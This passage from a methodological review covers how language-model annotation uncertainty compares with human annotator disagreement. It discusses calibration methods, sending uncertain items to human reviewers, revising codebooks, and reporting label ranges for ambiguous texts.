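The narrower distributions were also further from people's judgments. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's preference with the average human preference on MT-Bench, a set of 1,814 pairs of replies. Having the judge explain first raised GPT-4o's mean squared error from 0.097 to 0.115, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.104 to 0.129. This error depends on which reply the judge prefers as well as on how uncertain the judge is. The human averages are rough because each pair had fewer than two human judgments on average.

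This seems to conflict with the result that step-by-step reasoning helped chat models predict disagreement, but the difference is probably due to the task. The chat models in the study by Ni and colleagues had to estimate how people would split, so reasoning could bring up reasons for disagreement, whereas the judges had to choose a grade. Once a judge has written an argument for a grade of 7, the next token will almost certainly be "7", however uncertain the judge was before it started. Generating the reasoning and grade several times would recover some of that uncertainty, because different runs can argue for different grades.

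Token probabilities can also reflect habits unrelated to the item. When Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o assigned an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 but only 0.002 to each number next to it. The many peaks in its distribution mostly came from this preference for round numbers, though they could look like several camps of opinion.

### The same people judging texts and images

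Riedler and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' entropy and human uncertainty, and their design helps to show why. The same five people judged each statement twice, first against a short text and then against the photograph that the text described, so researchers can see whether switching from text to image affects people and models in the same way.

Average human entropy was 0.47 for texts and 0.54 for images, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But 11 of the 13 models were more uncertain about the images. The models were also much less accurate on images, where the best matched the majority label 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the best on texts. Their extra uncertainty probably came from difficulty in interpreting photographs, since people did not clearly disagree more about the images.

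Riedler and colleagues counted plausible labels using *conformal prediction*, which sets a probability cut-off from items with known labels and keeps every label above it. The number of labels kept was about as weakly related to human uncertainty as entropy was. That number is a crude measure because there were only three possible labels.

### Labels that no annotator chose

*The Ghost Annotator* applies conformal prediction to content moderation. It tests four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of posts and comments that people rated for hate speech, offensiveness, violence or unacceptability. The uncertainty score measures how unusual a label is compared with those in a calibration set. The study focuses on "ghost predictions", where the model gives a label that no annotator chose.

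Larger models were less certain than smaller ones overall, but more certain when they made ghost predictions. If this pattern holds more widely, flagging uncertain answers for human review would miss some of the larger models' most unusual labels.

The number of ghost predictions depends heavily on the number of annotators. In the offensiveness dataset, each comment had 32 annotators on average, who together used 92% of the available ratings. In the violence dataset, each post had about six annotators, who together used only 35%. A rating picked at random would therefore be a ghost prediction 8% of the time for offensiveness and 65% for violence. With more annotators, many of the ghost predictions about violence might have matched an annotator's rating.

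The paper concludes that model uncertainty rises with annotator disagreement, and that the relationship is strongest where ghost predictions are rare. The evidence is hard to interpret. The correlations cover only ghost predictions, so they exclude every case in which the model agreed with at least one annotator. The paper also describes the strongest correlation between the uncertainty score and annotators' departures from the majority as negative. Taken literally, this means the models were less uncertain on the comments that divided annotators most.

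### Comparisons with prompt spread

Of these signals, only repeated runs have been compared with prompt spread on the same items to see which better tracks human disagreement. In the political science tasks, prompt spread separated disputed texts from agreed ones for more models than repeated runs did. But the test gave prompt spread some advantages. Prompt spread used 64 answers per text, while repeated runs used ten, and some of the varied prompts left out the classification rules. A fairer test would compare 64 runs of one prompt with 64 paraphrases that all include the rules.

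Stated proportions and token probabilities have not been tested even that far. Ni and colleagues compared stated proportions with repeated runs but did not reword the question to measure prompt spread. The survey studies by Moore and colleagues used a single prompt template. Riedler and colleagues shuffled the answer letters but gave each model only one order per item. Wang and colleagues showed judges each pair of replies in both orders, but averaged the results to cancel any bias towards the first reply instead of using the difference to measure uncertainty.

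The published results cannot show which signal is best, because they come from different tasks and use different measures. Stated proportions had a VarCorr of 0.37 on hate speech, similar to the correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 implied for GPT-OSS's prompt spread on political texts. However, the hate speech posts had at least four annotators each and the political texts had three coders, and the items people would dispute may be easier to identify in one set than in the other.

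## Correcting the mismatch and using the signal in annotation work

If a model's answers vary too little overall, a researcher can correct this by rescaling their spread by a single number. Rescaling won't help if the answers vary on the wrong items, because they don't contain the information about which items human annotators disagree on.

### Rescaling changes the amount of uncertainty but not its order

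For yes/no labels, the usual correction rescales the log-odds. If a share p of the prompts give "yes", the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). They are zero for an even split and move away from zero as the prompts approach agreement. Dividing every item's log-odds by the same constant greater than 1 moves all the shares towards one half.

Suppose a model says "yes" to item A under 90% of prompts and to item B under 80%. The odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1 and 2 to 1.

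| Item | Share | Standard deviation | Rescaled share | Rescaled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

If 75% of annotators say "yes" to A and 67% to B, the correction is perfect. If 67% say "yes" to A and 75% to B, the model's average spread is still right, but the model ranks B as the more disputed item when people disagree more about A. Dividing by a different positive constant would not fix the ranking, because the spread depends only on how far the log-odds are from zero, and the division never changes which item is further away.

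With three or more labels, rescaling can change the order of items by entropy. Suppose 20 prompts split 10–10–0 on one item and 18–1–1 on another, giving entropies of 1 bit and 0.57 bits. Dividing the log-probabilities by two leaves the even split unchanged but turns the other into about 68%, 16% and 16%, with an entropy of 1.23 bits. The order reverses even though the researcher has learned nothing new about either item.

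Rescaling also has no effect on an item on which every prompt agrees, because its log-odds are infinite and remain infinite when divided by two. A common fix is to add *pseudo-counts*, for example one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no". Eight "yes" answers out of eight then become nine out of ten, with a standard deviation of 0.30. But every unanimous item gets the same 0.30, whether it is obvious to everyone or people disagree about it in a way the model's answers don't reflect. Refusals can also make an item look more uncertain only because there are fewer answers. If only four of the eight replies are usable and all say "yes", the adjusted share is five out of six and the standard deviation rises to 0.37.

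Majority labels are a poor source for the constant because they lead to too little smoothing. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested three image classifiers on images with about 50 human labels each, and three small language models on sentence pairs with 100 each. The constant that best matched the human label distributions was about 1.3 times the one fitted to majority labels for images, and 2.2 to 3.5 times for sentence pairs. Some of the gap for sentence pairs may have other causes. Dogah fitted the two constants on different examples, and the language models were often wrong on the disputed pairs, where flattening their probabilities also reduces the penalty for wrong answers.

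Baan and colleagues found the opposite error with RoBERTa, which was less certain than the annotators. A constant fitted to majority labels can evidently leave a model either too certain or too uncertain, so a researcher needs several human labels per item for at least a sample of items. The sample can be fairly small because the researcher has only one number to estimate.

### Calibrating emotion labels

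Inoshita and colleagues tried three corrections on their models' emotion labels for 2,000 Reddit comments. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the comments and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been the test set. The spread in this study came from repeated runs at four temperatures, not from different prompts.

- **Temperature scaling** divides the log-probabilities by one constant.
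- **Bias correction** subtracts the average amount by which a model overuses each emotion. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, chose disapproval 18 percentage points too often.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a separate curve for each emotion that converts the model's share into a human share. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.

The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human labels, where lower is better.

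| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Temperature scaling, the only one of the three corrections that adjusts just the overall amount of uncertainty, reduced the divergence by 1% to 4%. Isotonic regression reduced it by 12% to 14% for three of the models. Most of that reduction probably came from correcting bias in the models' average answers, meaning how often they chose each emotion. Qwen had little of this bias, and both corrections that adjust each emotion separately made its results worse.

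Isotonic regression can also change which comments look uncertain. Suppose a model always chooses disapproval for one comment and chooses it half the time for another, and the fitted curve converts these shares to 40% and 20%. The first comment now looks more uncertain than the second, although the model's answers to it never varied. This can happen because the curve is fitted to human labels. Inoshita and colleagues write that isotonic regression improved the correlation between model and human entropy, but they give no figures for the improvement.

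How a researcher collects the answers can matter more than rescaling them afterwards. The rank correlation between Qwen's entropy and human entropy was 0.11 at temperature zero and 0.21 at 0.3, with no further gain at 1.0. Some randomness revealed differences between comments that did not appear when Qwen gave only its most probable answer. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.22 at every temperature.

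RoBERTa, trained on human emotion labels, did much better than any of the four, with a divergence of 0.30 and an entropy correlation of 0.47. Its lead may be overstated, though, because its training data may have included some of the test comments. The 2,000 comments came from the full collection of 58,011, and RoBERTa was trained on part of that collection.

### Training a model on how people split

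Lu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, using datasets with three to six annotators per text. For each text, GPT-4o wrote an explanation that included reasons for the majority label and reasons some people might disagree with it.

In the first phase, the model learned to produce the label, the explanation and a confidence score. Training gave more weight to the label when annotators agreed and to the explanation when they disagreed. In the second phase, the model wrote several outputs for each text, and training reinforced those that scored above their average. The score rewarded good explanations and a confidence close to the annotators' split.

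The table gives averages over the three datasets, calculated from the published figures. Distance is the average total variation distance from the annotators' shares, and correlation is the Pearson correlation with those shares.

| | Qwen distance | Qwen correlation | Llama distance | Llama correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
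| Trained on labels, explanations and confidence | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Full two-phase method | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Adding explanations and confidence scores, before any of the more elaborate steps, produced most of the reduction in distance beyond majority-label training. Accuracy fell slightly when they were added, so better labels can't explain the shorter distance. Models trained on majority labels put many texts close to 0% or 100%, and the full method moved more of them into the middle. This is good evidence that the training reduced overconfidence relative to annotators. Another useful baseline would be a model that gives every text the same confidence, such as 76%.

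The evidence on structure is weaker, because a model can raise the correlation by choosing the right label. Suppose 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of annotators call four texts sarcastic, and a model calls them sarcastic on 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% of prompts. The correlation is 0.86, but the model is equally uncertain about all four texts, while people disagree most about the middle two. Correlating the variance of the model's answers with the variance of the annotators' labels would directly test whether the model is more uncertain where people disagree more.

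The gains in correlation hardly carried over to new tasks. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen on offensiveness and tested it on sarcasm, the distance fell from 0.42 for the untrained model to 0.26, but the correlation stayed at about 0.35. When they trained it on sarcasm and tested it on offensiveness, the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.23 and the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.53. Part of the improvement in distance came from better labels, since accuracy on sarcasm rose from 49% to 75%. A model seems to learn general caution more easily than it learns what people will dispute in an unfamiliar task.

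A team without enough human labels to train a model can compare several models instead. In the political science tasks, disagreement between models separated disputed from agreed texts better than the spread of any one model's answers across prompts did. The models should come from different developers. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models from different companies differed much more than models from the same company. They had first tried to get varied answers by having models imitate particular experts, using the experts' writing and dissertations, but the personas produced little variation.

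### Sending uncertain items to people

The most direct use of spread is to decide which items people should label. *CoAnnotating* (2023) ranks items by the entropy of a model's answers, keeps the model's labels for the items with the lowest entropy, and gives the rest to human annotators. This method uses only the ranking, so the model's overconfidence doesn't matter as long as the order is right.

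The main risk is missing disputed items on which the model never changes its answer. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, coders disagreed on 395 of 1,400 texts. If people reviewed every text whose label changed when GPT-OSS ran the same prompt ten times, they would review about 273 texts and find 160 of the disputed ones. That is twice as many as they would find in a random selection of the same size, but they would still miss 235. With Gemma 3 27B, the same procedure would find only about eight of the 395. Prompt spread has the same weakness, because a text that gets the same label under every wording goes unreviewed.

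Steady answers can also be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models that selected genes by a statistical threshold gave nearly identical answers in every run, but some selections shared no genes with the correct list.

Having people check a random sample of the low-spread items guards against both problems. If 5% of those items are disputed or wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Without such a check, all the human labels come from difficult items and can't be used to estimate how often the model is wrong on the apparently easy ones. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) addresses this kind of problem with a method that uses the model's stated confidence to help decide which items need human labels. It then combines the human and model labels into an estimate that remains valid when the model's labels are imperfect.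 In one of the paper's tests, relying on model labels alone led to a wrong conclusion about the stance of texts.

An uncertain item also needs more than one reviewer. If a text divides people evenly, a single reviewer will choose one label, and the final dataset will not show the disagreement.

### Revising the codebook

Disputed items can also reveal gaps in the codebook, the written rules for applying the labels. He et al. tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring in which two experts had labelled 29 kinds of teaching move. Six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 new utterances. GPT 5.6 Sol then revised the codebook using the cases where the models disagreed, with different kinds of help from the experts. The researchers measured how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other utterances.

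| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled 120 disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision after six months | 57.8% |

The model working alone could identify where the labels conflicted, but not which reading the experts intended. Once it had 120 expert decisions with reasons, accuracy rose by more than 11 points, with the largest gains on the labels that models had disagreed about most. This supports the idea that making rules clearer requires new information from people, although He and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the models became uncertain about the same cases as the experts.

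The labelling took each expert about three hours, but that figure is misleading on its own because the experts had already spent six months on the project, and their reasons drew on what they had learned. The comparison with their final codebook is also uncertain, because they did not update earlier labels when the rules changed. A codebook that works well for models may be harder for people to use.

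Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample that people code by hand, then using disagreement between models to find further difficult cases. The random sample is important because a gap in the rules produces no disagreement if every model, or every prompt, fills it the same way. They also advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreements may only show that it can't follow the rules.

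A revised rule such as "code every unclear text as no" would raise agreement among people and models alike, but the labels might no longer measure what the researcher set out to study.

### Reporting a range for disputable labels

Some texts remain ambiguous under even the clearest rules. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing each text into a category. Suppose 10 of 100 texts are ambiguous, and 27 of the other 90 are positive. The positive share then lies between 0.27, if all the ambiguous texts count as negative, and 0.37, if they all count as positive.

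In general, let Aᵢ be 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ be its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Over N texts,

lower bound = Σ(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / N

upper bound = lower bound + ΣAᵢ / N

The width of the range is the share of ambiguous texts. Unlike a confidence interval, the range won't get narrower if you collect more texts of the same kind. If two readings are both defensible, the range includes the results of both, without assuming that the human split is the right way to weight them.

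Nobody can check a large collection by hand for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first guess, Âᵢ. People then check a random subset, and the correction is

Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ/π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if people checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that a text is checked. The corrected value Ãᵢ replaces Aᵢ in the bounds.

Suppose the models flag 100 of 1,000 texts as ambiguous, and 270 of the other 900 have positive labels. The uncorrected range is again 0.27 to 0.37. People check 200 randomly chosen texts, so each checked text stands for five. They find nine ambiguous texts that the models missed and five flagged texts that are clear. The net gain of four corresponds to 20 in the full collection, which raises the estimated number of ambiguous texts to 120.

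The correction also changes the number of clear positives. If six of the nine missed texts and two of the five wrongly flagged texts had positive labels, that number falls by four in the sample and by 20 in the collection, to 250. The corrected range is then 0.25 to 0.37. Its endpoints are estimates, because another random sample would contain different mistakes. The range's width of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.017.

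The correction works on average no matter how poor the first guess is, so a researcher with only one model could use prompt spread instead of disagreement between models. A poor guess makes the result less precise, because the random check then contains more mistakes to scale up. Without the random check, disputed texts on which the models' answers are steady count as clear, and the range is too narrow. Wrongly calling a clear text ambiguous only widens the range, so Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second reading. The simple formula also assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct. An extended version uses the same random sample to correct errors in those labels.

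The method extends to regression, where each text's label raises or lowers a coefficient by a known amount. Labelling each ambiguous text whichever way lowers the coefficient gives its lowest possible value. Nakamura and colleagues applied this to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to study which countries present climate change as a security issue. In a random sample of 200 passages, they judged 24 to be ambiguous. One passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not suggest that the Security Council should deal with it. A coefficient could change sign depending on how such passages were labelled. Two standard methods gave much more precise results, but only because they assumed that every passage had one correct label.

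When many passages are ambiguous, the range can be too wide to be useful, especially for a rare label. With 12% of passages ambiguous, the range for a simple share is 12 percentage points wide. In an earlier sample of the same speeches, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so the range would be almost as large as the share.
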